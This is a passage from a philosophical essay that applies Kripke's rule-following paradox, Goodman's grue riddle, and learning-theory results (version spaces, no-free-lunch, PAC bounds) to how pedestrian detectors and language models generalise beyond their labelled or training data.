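Kripke's response, which he calls a sceptical solution, concedes that no fact about Jones alone makes her mean plus, and instead describes when other people may say that she does. They may say so when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when her mistakes look like failed attempts at addition rather than like "5". This way of talking is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. If we consider Jones in isolation, whatever seems right to her will count as right, but other people can tell her that she has gone wrong.

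But a whole community can make the same mistake. Boghossian points out that if he can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people like him. A theory on which agreement makes an application correct would imply that "horse" covers such cows. Boghossian is criticizing a theory from an earlier book by Crispin Wright. Kripke himself declines to define the right answer to a sum as the one that most people would give.

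Kripke avoids the problem of the cow in this way, but he faces another. On the usual reading, his solution is that talk of meaning doesn't state facts, whereas other talk is really true or false. But whether any sentence is true depends on what it means. Boghossian argues that if meaning isn't a factual matter, then truth isn't either, so Kripke can't contrast the two kinds of talk in this way.

The worry about shared error also applies to labels. Suppose a shop has put a life-size cardboard policeman on the pavement, and every annotator who sees the photograph marks it as a pedestrian. They all agree and are all wrong, as anyone who walked past the shop could tell, so agreement about photographs can't be what makes a label correct. But a closer look at the woman in the wheelchair wouldn't settle whether "pedestrian" applies to her. If everyone who used the word came to count wheelchair users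 as pedestrians, it's hard to see what they could still be mistaken about. The appeal to a community is therefore much stronger in disagreements about what a word covers than in disagreements about what an object is, where it is weak.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They observe that a community's ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The same observation applies to images. A detection score computed on nuScenes today still excludes wheelchairs because the 2019 scheme did, and the score gives someone who thinks this is a mistake no way to dispute it.

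Although the benchmark is frozen, the developers who use it can still study a failure, argue about it, change the labels and retrain the detector. If correction by other people is what holds a speaker to a rule, it reaches the detector through these developers, usually some time after the detector has acted.

### Replies that reject the sceptic's question

Some philosophers think Kripke should not have accepted the sceptic's starting point. John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), argues that the paradox depends on the mistaken assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. If it did, every interpretation would need a further one, and nothing would settle whether 1002 or 1004 comes next. McDowell relies on the second half of §201, where Wittgenstein says that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it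 in what they do.

In §198, Wittgenstein first suggests that a traveller follows a sign-post because someone trained him to react to it. He then objects that this only explains how the traveller came to turn the way he does. He adds, in a passage that *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution* by Hintikka quotes, that a person goes by a sign-post only where there is a regular use of sign-posts, a custom. McDowell thinks that a description of this custom must mention right and wrong turnings. If we described only people who reliably move in the same direction when they see an arrow, we would leave out the difference between following the sign and ignoring it.

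Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), also reject Kripke's reading. They hold that he pictures a rule and its applications as separate things and then looks for something to connect them. On their view, writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what we call adding two. Someone who had no idea whether 1002 or 1004 accords with "+2" wouldn't understand the instruction. So neither a fact about Jones's mind nor the agreement of her neighbours is needed to connect the rule to its applications.

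Some find this unsatisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can ask what makes standards of correctness possible even if we don't assume that all understanding is interpretation. Hintikka, who thinks Kripke misread Wittgenstein, complains that the appeal to custom forces a philosopher to accept a whole practice all at once, without analysing the rules inside it.

These replies deal well with the fallen man. An engineer who looks at his photograph applies the word "pedestrian" without first interpreting it. She has used the word all her life, and nobody has a custom of using it for quedestrians. The detector's "no" is then an error by the standard of ordinary use, even if the detector follows no rule, just as a thermometer can give a wrong reading without understanding temperature. But the custom for "pedestrian", unlike the custom for "+", doesn't give an answer in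 every case. *DrivIng* would classify a woman pushing a bicycle differently from most readers of the Tempe report. Its makers and those readers all know English, so pointing to the practice shows only that it is divided in her case.

Hannah Ginsborg, in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), looks for something between a bare disposition and the grasp of a rule. A child who has learned to count in twos, for example, may say 42 after 40 without being able to state a rule, or even having the concept of adding two. Ginsborg thinks the child can still take 42 to be appropriate given what she said before. This attitude is primitive in that it doesn't rest on a rule, so the sceptic has no rule to reinterpret. On this account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums and to take them, in this primitive way, to fit one's earlier use.

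The attitude supplies some of the "should" that a bare disposition lacks. But the pupil who writes 1004 also takes his answer to fit. Ginsborg can plausibly say that he means something else by "+2". That reply is less plausible for Smith, who forgets to carry and is content with 28, because we want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. The objection about errors therefore still needs a separate answer.

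Nothing in a conventional detector plainly corresponds to Ginsborg's attitude. The detector outputs a confidence score with each answer, but that score is another number that training has adjusted to match the labels. If the detector outputs "no" for the fallen man with 98 per cent confidence, that confidence does not make "no" appropriate.

### Addition beyond the training length

Barman and colleagues draw on Kripke to argue that success on a finite test doesn't establish that a model has acquired a rule, even when the test contains unfamiliar cases, because the test only adds more examples to a finite record. They support this with experiments on addition, which has a known right answer for numbers of any length.

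They trained several language models further on 50,000 sums, using numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | plain text | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
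| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | auxiliary training | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | auxiliary training | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
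| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | auxiliary training | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B, trained on plain text, got about 94 per cent of sums right when the numbers were as long as those in its training data, but almost none when they were one or two digits longer.

Barman and colleagues tried six remedies, three of them on addition. The column decoder gives the model digits already lined up in columns and produces the answer from the units upwards. Auxiliary training keeps ordinary text but adds numerical information to each number, and trains the model to track properties such as size and carrying. Abacus positions give the model each digit's column, but not the procedure for carrying. Abacus positions did best on long sums, which the researchers treat as a positive result because it shows that this kind of model can do longer sums.

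They tested the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They put the rule in the prompt, telling the model to assume the statement is true, read from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. They also trained a small model to write down the running verdict after each number, and tried a scoring function designed to preserve more information across a long sequence. Stating the rule helped on short and medium sequences, and writing out the steps extended the range of lengths on which the model succeeded. With every remedy they tried on either task, accuracy still collapsed as the inputs grew longer.

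The experiment with the rule in the prompt resembles Jones's appeal to an instruction. Her appeal fails because Kripke's sceptic can ask which rule her words express, whereas the experiment fails because the model doesn't reliably follow an instruction whose meaning everyone agrees on.

Another test shows that a correct answer may not come from the procedure the model was given. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step method for adding and asked them to record every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums out of 100 right, but it recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero at every step and then gave the right answer, 96460.

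Barman and colleagues say that the problem of plus and quus predicts the collapse on longer sums. I think this claims too much. Kripke's argument would apply equally to a model that added perfectly up to a million digits, since some quus-like function differs from plus only after that. People also learn to add from a finite number of lessons and then manage longer sums, so a finite training set can't by itself explain the failure. The researchers acknowledge that their test combines two abilities, representing a long numeral and adding it, and that stronger methods or tools might do better. The models in the table are also small by the standards of 2026. The experiments do answer the prediction question for these models, since a high score on familiar lengths was a poor guide to performance on slightly longer ones.

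All of these results come from language models working on text. The percentages don't carry over to images, but the argument about tests does. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls an image classifier that treated snow as the sign of a wolf, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. It could have passed any test made of similar pictures. Likewise, if a detector finds every pedestrian in a test set where nobody is lying down, that result is no evidence about whether it would detect the fallen man.

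Images are also less convenient to study than addition. Photographs have no counterpart to the number of digits, so no single scale measures how far a new scene is from the training data. The researchers could use arithmetic to mark a 21-digit sum as wrong, but somebody has to decide whether a woman in a wheelchair is a pedestrian before anyone can mark "no" as wrong for her.

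## Goodman's "grue" and classes that change outside the data

An engineer who wants the detector to output "yes" for the fallen man because he resembles the people in the labelled images has to say which resemblances count. The engineer might argue that the man has a head, limbs and clothes, as they do, and differs only in posture. But he also resembles a rolled-up carpet, which is long, low and horizontal too. If resemblance to the labelled examples were enough to decide who belongs to the class, a finite dataset could fix the whole of it.

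The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty precise. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) he observed that if every class counts as a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. In a world of three objects, A, B and C, the objects A and B share two classes, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Each other pair also shares two. Similarity therefore distinguishes things only after somebody has picked out the properties that matter, and Goodman had already argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples alone can't pick them out.

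### Green, grue and bleen

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, and let $t$ be some future time. Goodman's word "grue" applies to a thing examined before $t$ if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. An emerald does not need to change colour to be grue, because a grue emerald is either a green one examined before $t$ or a blue one not examined before $t$.

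Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore have the same supporting instances and no known counterexamples. But an emerald first examined after $t$ should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

Goodman calls a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. He takes for granted that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and his "new riddle of induction" is the question of what distinguishes them. The old riddle was David Hume's question of whether past regularities justify any prediction at all. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025), Goodman accepts that they don't, and asks only why people treat the "green" statement as a legitimate conjecture and not the "grue" one.

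Whether "grue" or "green" needs a time in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" has to mention a time to define "grue", which is why most people first reply that "grue" is the more complicated word. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the same time to define "green".

| Word | Defined from "green" and "blue" | Defined from "grue" and "bleen" |
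|---|---|---|
| green | basic | grue if examined before $t$, otherwise bleen |
| blue | basic | bleen if examined before $t$, otherwise grue |
| grue | green if examined before $t$, otherwise blue | basic |
| bleen | blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green | basic |

A rule against words whose definitions mention a time would ban "grue" for English speakers and "green" for people who start with "grue" and "bleen" and define "green" in terms of them. The definitions give no reason to start with one pair of words rather than the other, so we need a reason from elsewhere.

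### Pedecones and daywalkers

The same construction works for a street dataset. Let $T$ be the day after the last labelled recording, let $c$ be the intended class as before, and let $k(x)$ be "yes" when input $x$ shows a traffic cone. Call something a "pedecone" if it belongs to this class:

$$
g(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ was recorded before } T \\ k(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
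$$

Every labelled pedestrian is a pedecone and no labelled cone is. From $T$ onwards, cones are pedecones and people are not. Goodman has a similar word, "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before $t$ and to roses examined later. The reply in the table above also applies to the objection that "pedecone" is needlessly complicated. A partner word for cones before $T$ and pedestrians afterwards would make "pedestrian" look just as contrived.

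Nobody worries that a detector will start braking for cones at midnight. A more realistic case needs no invented date. Suppose a company's drivers record all its data on summer weekdays between nine and five, and everyone who passes the cameras is upright. Call something a "daywalker" if it belongs to this class:

$$
w(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows an upright figure in daylight} \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
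$$

The drivers' working hours correspond to $t$ here. All the labelled examples lie on one side of a boundary, and the rival class differs from the intended one on the other side. No one at the company decided to restrict the class "pedestrian" to people seen in daylight.

The class of daywalkers is more dangerous than the class of pedecones because a detector could learn it. The date of a recording usually leaves no trace in the image, so a detector that receives only images cannot pick out pedecones. Daylight does show in the colour values. The similarity that the engineer hoped to rely on shows there too, but it doesn't always help her. In a dark image, a woman may be a few slightly lighter patches on black. Compared colour value by colour value, that image is probably closer to one of an empty road at night than to a photograph of the same woman at noon. By that measure she doesn't belong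 with the labelled pedestrians, and "daywalker" describes the resemblance better than "pedestrian" does.

Briggs (2015) argues in *The Problem of Grue Isn't* that knowledge of causes removes the problem. We expect emeralds to stay green because we expect whatever makes them green to stay the same, and we know of no cause that would produce blue ones from a certain date. He points out that grue-like reasoning works where we do know of such a cause, as with leaves in autumn. Goodman could ask what counts as a cause "staying the same", since a cause that produces grue stones throughout has also stayed the same in one sense. Still, an engineer would reject "daywalker" in roughly the way Briggs describes, because nightfall changes what a camera records but not who is walking along the road. She knows this from living among people, since the company's labelled images include none from the evening.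 Knowledge of causes also doesn't help with the woman in the wheelchair, because that dispute isn't about what will happen to her.

### How grue differs from quus

"Daywalker" and "quedestrian", the rival class built from Kripke's example, are both functions that match the intended class on every labelled example but return "no" for some members of that class outside the labelled data. Goodman and Kripke ask different questions about such functions.

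Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" as known. We don't yet know the colour of the unexamined emeralds, but we can look after $t$, and a single green one will refute "All emeralds are grue". Kripke takes the arithmetic as known and asks what made Jones mean addition by "plus", which we can't learn by doing more sums. He notes that grue can raise the same problem if we ask what shows that Jones didn't always mean grue by "green". If she did, then from $t$ on she ought to stop calling newly examined green emeralds "green", and looking at the emeralds won't show whether she ought to.

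Suppose the company's annotators are about to label their first night recordings. Goodman asks which class their existing labels give us reason to expect them to follow. If they mark a woman on a dark road as a pedestrian, anyone who predicted "daywalker" was wrong. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes the new label correct, since the annotators might have meant "daywalker" all along and made a mistake. Goodman's question about evidence and Kripke's question about the standard for correct labelling may need separate answers, although Lewis hoped that a single idea would answer both.

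### Entrenchment

Goodman bases his own answer on how people have used a predicate in the past. People project a predicate when they adopt a general statement containing it after checking some but not all of the instances. A predicate is well entrenched if people have projected it often. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict over unexamined cases, Goodman rejects the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever. Entrenchment belongs to the class a word picks out rather than to the word, so the French "vert" shares the entrenchment of "green", and a new term can inherit some from related older terms.

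This doesn't imply that "green" matches some division in nature. Goodman (1984) later wrote that valid induction requires "right categorization" and that a system of categories is neither true nor false.

Scorzato objects that nobody has explained how to measure entrenchment. It is unclear, for example, whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day counts as much as one that physicists at CERN spent twenty years preparing. He also thinks the rule gives wrong answers even when it is clear how to apply it. An old theory patched with many special corrections has a longer record than a simple new one, yet scientists rightly prefer the new one.

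The second objection is serious for physics, where scientists often need new predicates. It matters less for "pedestrian", because people have long relied on generalizations about pedestrians in road planning, accident statistics and insurance, while nobody has relied on any about daywalkers. Goodman doesn't require a class to serve scientific purposes, so one drawn for other human purposes is at no disadvantage. But "people on foot" and "people on foot or in wheelchairs" both have a history of use, so the rule doesn't clearly settle whether the woman in the wheelchair counts as a pedestrian.

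Goodman's rule also depends on an answer to Kripke. To tell whether "pedestrian" is entrenched, we have to know which class people were projecting when they used the word. Kripke's sceptic would say that no fact about them settles whether it was pedestrians or quedestrians, in which case neither class has its own record of past projections. Goodman can reasonably reply that he never set out to explain meaning. Entrenchment then answers only the evidence question, for people who already share a language.

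### Quine's standards of similarity

Quine took up the riddle in "Natural Kinds" (1969). On his view, a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of a kind, and things of one kind are similar to each other. Two green emeralds are similar in colour, whereas two grue emeralds may not be, since one can be green and the other blue. He argues that people are born with a standard of similarity, since a child could never learn "yellow" from examples if all differences between things struck her as equally large. Natural selection explains why this innate standard suits the world fairly well, because animals that grouped things badly tended to die before they could breed.

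Quine considers a way to define a kind from just two examples, a typical member $a$, which he calls the paradigm, and a thing $b$ that falls just outside, which he calls the foil:

$$
K(a, b) = \{\, z : a \text{ is more similar to } z \text{ than to } b \,\}
$$

In a dataset, a woman labelled "pedestrian" could serve as $a$ and an unmarked lamp post as $b$. Anything more similar to the woman than the lamp post is would then count as a pedestrian. Quine rejects the definition because overall similarity combines every respect in which things can be alike, so something may closely resemble a red object in shape, weight and smell without being red. Likewise, a cyclist of the woman's height in a similar coat may resemble her more than the fallen man does. Many paradigms and foils would work better than one of each, but only by showing which respects of similarity matter, and the labels don't show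 this for respects that never varied among the examples.

Innate standards probably explain why reviewers agree at once that the fallen man is a person. A newly initialized detector doesn't share these standards. It has an inductive bias instead, and the "no free lunch" results in learning theory show that no such bias suits every possible class. The bias may also lead the detector to use features that people don't notice. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in his work on adversarial examples that some of these features may support predictions well.

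Even people's innate sense of similarity fits "person" better than "pedestrian". A driver who steps out of a parked car becomes a pedestrian, though his face and clothes stay the same. A woman pushing a bicycle may look more like a cyclist than like a man standing in a crowd, yet the Tempe investigators called such a woman a pedestrian.

Quine expected science to improve on our innate standard of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but a zoologist who knows its ancestry groups it with the kangaroo, because ancestry predicts much else about the animal. No comparable discovery about a woman and her bicycle would show that her "cyclist" label in *DrivIng* was wrong.

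Scorzato is sceptical of the whole approach and doubts that anyone can explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that successful physics uses it. He also notes that one can build an absurd theory entirely from natural kinds by stating a crude law and adding a long list of exceptions. "Daywalker" partly shares that structure, since "person", "upright" and "daylight" are ordinary concepts and only their combination is suspect.

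### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis looked for the standard in the world instead of in human psychology. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepts that there is a property for every class of things, so being grue is a property. But he thinks only a small minority of properties are natural, in the sense that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. The perfectly natural ones are those that a complete physics would mention, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones. The chain for green is long, but the chain for grue is longer, since its definition needs green, blue and a time. This is true even for a speaker who grew up with "grue", because the definitions start from physics rather than from anyone's vocabulary.

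Lewis applied the same idea to Kripke's problem. When we interpret Jones, we look for an assignment of meanings that makes sense of what she does. Plus and quus both fit her past sums, and Lewis says the correct interpretation is the more natural one, plus. This avoids Kripke's objection to simplicity, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that Jones meant plus, rather than as evidence that she did.

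This supplies a fact of the sort the sceptic said was missing, but it is less clear whether that fact justifies Jones's answer. When she says 125, she doesn't have the greater naturalness of addition in mind as a reason, and she may never have heard of the idea. A defender could reply that if she does mean plus, she needs only the arithmetic and a wish to speak truly to justify her answer.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness works better for addition than for "pedestrian". The most natural class close to "pedestrian" is probably "human being", which includes cyclists and drivers. Labels that put cyclists in a separate class rule it out, and Lewis can accept that, because he weighs naturalness against fit with how people use a word. Naturalness can then count against daywalkers, who need two extra conditions, and far more heavily against pedecones. But any physical definition of "pedestrian" already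 has to say what roads, vehicles and walking are. These are so far removed from basic properties such as mass and charge that it's hard to believe one way of classifying a person who pushes a bicycle is physically more natural than another. A company that counts her as a cyclist may be making a dangerous choice, but it isn't overlooking a natural boundary between classes.

### Simplicity

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, say that learning theory deals with grue through Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They warn that the simplest hypothesis may be wrong, and mention a classifier that seemed to identify criminals from their portraits. According to a later rebuttal, the classifier was sorting the portraits by whether the person frowned. Frowning fitted the pictures and is a much simpler pattern than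 criminality.

The appeal to simplicity must also deal with the two vocabularies in the table. Complexity theory sets a limit on how much the choice between them can matter. Let $K_A(h)$ be the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis $h$ in language $A$, and $K_B(h)$ its length in language $B$. If each language can define the other's words, there is a constant $s$ such that

$$
|K_A(h) - K_B(h)| \leq s \quad \text{for every } h.
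$$

The constant is roughly the length of a dictionary between the two languages. A grue speaker can define "green" once, in one line, and then use it freely. That extra line adds almost nothing to a long theory about many minerals, but it can change which of two short sentences about emeralds is shorter, so this argument only partly answers the riddle.

Unlike grue speakers, who are imaginary, detectors are already in use on the road. They start from colour values, and training is supposed to find a definition of "person" in those terms. That definition is extremely long, and the definition of "daywalker" may be shorter. Upright people in good light look fairly alike, so a modest set of image patterns could cover most of them, while people in every posture and every light would need many more. An English speaker defines "daywalker" by adding conditions to "pedestrian", but a detector might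 learn to pick out daywalkers first and need additional patterns to cover all pedestrians.

Scorzato tries to settle which vocabulary may be treated as basic by asking what instruments can measure. He notes that simply counting a theory's assumptions doesn't work, because we can always define a quantity $\Xi$ that equals zero exactly when all of them hold, and then state the whole theory as $\Xi = 0$. To block this, he requires that a single direct measurement give a central value surrounded by a convex range of error, one that contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. For example, a thermometer can read 20 degrees, give or take one, but it can't give a single reading of "either about 20 or about 30".

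Suppose someone first examines a green emerald very close to $t$, with a clock accurate to the minute. In terms of colour and time, her result is one small region. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two, because the stone is grue if she examined it before $t$ and bleen if she examined it after. A supporter of grue can widen the result to cover the gap, but this makes it less accurate, since it then admits possibilities that the instruments excluded. Keeping only one of the two regions would claim more precision than the clock has. The remaining option is to posit a new quantity that some device detects directly, which adds assumptions and makes the theory longer.

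Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory $M$ as

$$
C(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}\,[P(M')],
$$

where $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision, a test that $\Xi = 0$ generally fails. Scientists should drop a theory, on his account, if a rival is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better in one of these ways. He offers this as a description of how scientists choose, and doesn't claim that simpler theories are likelier to be true.

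A more everyday difficulty, long after $t$, is telling whether a green emerald in a drawer is grue or bleen. It is grue if someone first examined it before $t$ and bleen if not, and if nobody wrote down the date, no instrument can determine which. Undated photographs create the same problem for pedecones, but the makers of a driving dataset normally store recording times. Daywalkers don't have this problem, because a camera registers brightness every time it takes a picture. "Brighter than this" and "tilted less than that" are also convex ranges. The only remaining objection to "daywalker" is the length of its extra conditions, and they count as extra only if we already have "pedestrian".

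Nobody can search through every equivalent formulation of a theory, so Scorzato estimates a theory's complexity from the way scientists ordinarily state it. "Pedestrian" then counts as short because people already have a word for the class, which brings back much of Goodman's entrenchment. The estimate is reasonable when two theories compete to describe the same facts, but the developers who argue about wheelchairs may agree on every fact about the street. "Person on foot" is shorter than "person on foot or in a wheelchair", but the shorter wording is no reason to leave wheelchair users out of the class.

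## A count of the classes that fit the same labels

Entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity are reasons for preferring one class to another when both fit the same examples. In machine learning, whatever gives a learner such a preference is its inductive bias. If the problem is small enough, we can count the classes that fit the labels, and then count how many of them remain when we add a bias.

### Sixteen cases

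Suppose a detector receives only four facts about each object: whether it is human, upright, on foot and moving. Anything that rests on its own feet counts as on foot, including a shop mannequin. A person sitting in a wheelchair counts as neither upright nor on foot. The four facts give $2^4 = 16$ possible cases, which make up all of $X$. A class assigns "yes" or "no" to each case, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ classes.

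An annotator labels a walking person "yes", a standing person "yes" and a standing mannequin "no". Each label eliminates half of the remaining classes, so 8,192 still fit. Exactly half of these include the fallen man, who is lying still, because every class that includes him has a partner that differs only in excluding him. The same is true of each of the other twelve unlabelled cases. More labels don't settle any case that is still unlabelled. Even when only one case is left, two classes fit, one that includes it and one that excludes it.

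The count changes if the learner may use only conjunctions, such as "human and upright". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each of the four attributes, which gives $3^4 = 81$ classes. The class with no members brings the total to 82.

| Label added | All classes that fit | Conjunctions that fit | Conjunctions that fit and include the fallen man |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65,536 | 82 | 16 |
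| walking person, "yes" | 32,768 | 16 | 2 |
| standing person, "yes" | 16,384 | 8 | 2 |
| standing mannequin, "no" | 8,192 | 4 | 1 |
| moving wheelchair user, "yes" | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell coined "version space" for the set of allowed classes that fit the labels. After three labels, the version space contains "human", "human and upright", "human and on foot", and "human, upright and on foot". Only "human" includes a woman moving along in a wheelchair. If the annotator labels her "yes", "human" is the only conjunction left, and the learner will also output "yes" for the fallen man, although no one has labelled a case like his.

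The four labels alone didn't settle the fallen man's case. If we reverse the answer that each of the 82 conjunctions gives for him, we get another set of 82 classes, and the same four labels again rule out all but one. The remaining class matches "human" except that it excludes him. A learner that used this set would be just as certain about him but would give the opposite answer.

The choice of attributes matters too. If sitting doesn't count as upright, a cyclist in the saddle is human, moving, not on foot and not upright, and so is the moving wheelchair user. If the annotator labels the cyclist "no" and the wheelchair user "yes", none of the 65,536 classes fits the labels. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) describe this as a fundamental difficulty for learners with a fixed language, since a learner may be unable to describe the intended class and so unable to learn it. They propose a way for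 a program to extend its language. Here a fifth attribute, "riding a vehicle", would be enough, and "human and not riding a vehicle" would then be the only conjunction that fits the labels. But this works only if the developers have already decided that a wheelchair isn't a vehicle.

### Why a learner needs a bias

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Mitchell drew a general conclusion from ties like the one over the fallen man. If a learner's only test of a class is whether it fits the labels, the learner has no reason to prefer either answer for an unlabelled case, so it can't generalise beyond the labels it has seen. Mitchell used "bias" for any basis for choosing between classes other than their fit with the labels. A bias in this sense isn't a defect, and he thought that knowledge of the subject and of the result's intended use could both supply one.

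A bias need not exclude any class. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes a scheme by Ray Solomonoff that keeps every computable hypothesis but gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Such a learner could eventually reach any of the 65,536 classes, but after three labels it would still favour some over others.

Mitchell's argument goes a little further than Goodman's. It shows that, for each unlabelled case, half of the classes that fit the labels include it and half exclude it, so rivals such as "grue" can't be dismissed as rare oddities. But this equal split makes the evidence evenly balanced only if every class deserves the same weight.

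### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known result in this area, Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, does give every class the same weight. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares learners by their off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on cases outside the training examples. For yes/no labels, the theorem implies that every learner's off-training-set error is one half when averaged over all possible target classes.

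The sixteen cases show why. After three labels, a learner outputs a class, which gives an answer for each of the 13 unlabelled cases. Of the 8,192 possible intended classes, one agrees with all 13 answers, 13 agree with 12 of them, 78 agree with 11, and so on. These counts are the same whichever class the learner outputs. Averaged over the 8,192 classes, the learner gets 6.5 of the 13 cases right, so one that outputs "human" does no better on average than one that reverses the answer of "human" on every unlabelled case.

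Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation. Developers often train several learners on part of the labelled data, test them on the rest, and use the one with the lowest error. In "anti-cross-validation" they would use the one with the highest error. If every class that fits the labels is given equal weight, both methods do equally well on average on unseen cases.

This sounds absurd, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. He uses equal weights to show that a learner's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, and says he isn't advocating them as a description of the world. Anyone who defends a particular learner has to argue that it handles the common problems well, not just that some problems are more common than others, because the common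 ones might suit a different learner.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think this still concedes too much to the theorem. They cite an analysis by Rao and colleagues in which equal weights describe a universe where nobody can learn anything. There, an annotator could label every kind of upright person "yes", and the next kind of object would still be as likely to be labelled "no" as "yes". Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore ask Wolpert to justify the equal weights, rather than asking everyone else to justify unequal ones. They keep a weaker claim, which involves no average, that any learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This claim is enough to support Mitchell's conclusion that every learner needs a bias.

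The objection is convincing in the case of pedestrians. A car company is more likely to intend the class "human" than the class "moving mannequins and people lying still". But we know this from how people use the word "pedestrian" and what companies want their cars to avoid, not from the labels.

### Guarantees relative to an allowed set

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the labelled data and a set of classes to choose from. Theorists call this set a model or a hypothesis class, and write it $H$. "Allowed set" is a clearer name when its members are themselves classes. The developers put their assumptions into the allowed set, so a fair test of the method measures how well it does given that set.

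One such method, empirical risk minimisation, outputs the member of $H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels. If $H$ is finite and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then the expected error of its output exceeds that of the best member by at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2m}},
$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. For the 82 conjunctions and 1,000 examples, this is about 4.7 percentage points. The opposite method, which outputs the member with the most mistakes, approaches the worst member at the same rate. So even though neither method is better under Wolpert's average, we have a good reason to use the first.

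The two results are compatible. When there are very many possible cases and all weights are equal, every member of a modest allowed set fixed in advance, even the best, will almost certainly be wrong about half the time. Getting close to the best member therefore has no benefit.

The guarantee doesn't justify the choice of allowed set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say so themselves, and add that anyone who tries to justify the choice soon has to rely on assumptions from outside machine learning. A developer who defends the conjunctions would have to draw on knowledge of streets and pedestrians to explain why those four attributes matter, and why the set should contain no rule with an exception for people lying still.

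### How many examples are enough

Learning theorists can also calculate how many examples a learner needs before its output is probably close to correct. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) describes the usual setting, which assumes an unknown but fixed distribution over inputs and their labels. The training examples and test cases are independent draws from this distribution. The error of a class is the probability that it disagrees with the label on a new draw.

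Suppose that some class in $H$ has an error greater than $\varepsilon$. It fits a random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ classes as bad as this. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this probability no higher than $\delta$, it is enough that

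$$
m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).
$$

For the 82 conjunctions, with an error limit of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of an unlucky sample, the bound is

$$
m \geq 100 \times (\ln 82 + \ln 20) \approx 740.2,
$$

so 741 examples are enough. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, every conjunction that fits all 741 labels will have an error of at most 1 per cent on new draws from the same distribution.

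If we allow all 65,536 classes, the same formula gives 1,409 examples. A learner with no restriction therefore has a guarantee too, but this doesn't contradict Mitchell. There are only 16 cases, and 1,409 draws will almost certainly include every case common enough to affect the average much, so the learner can memorise those and guess the rest.

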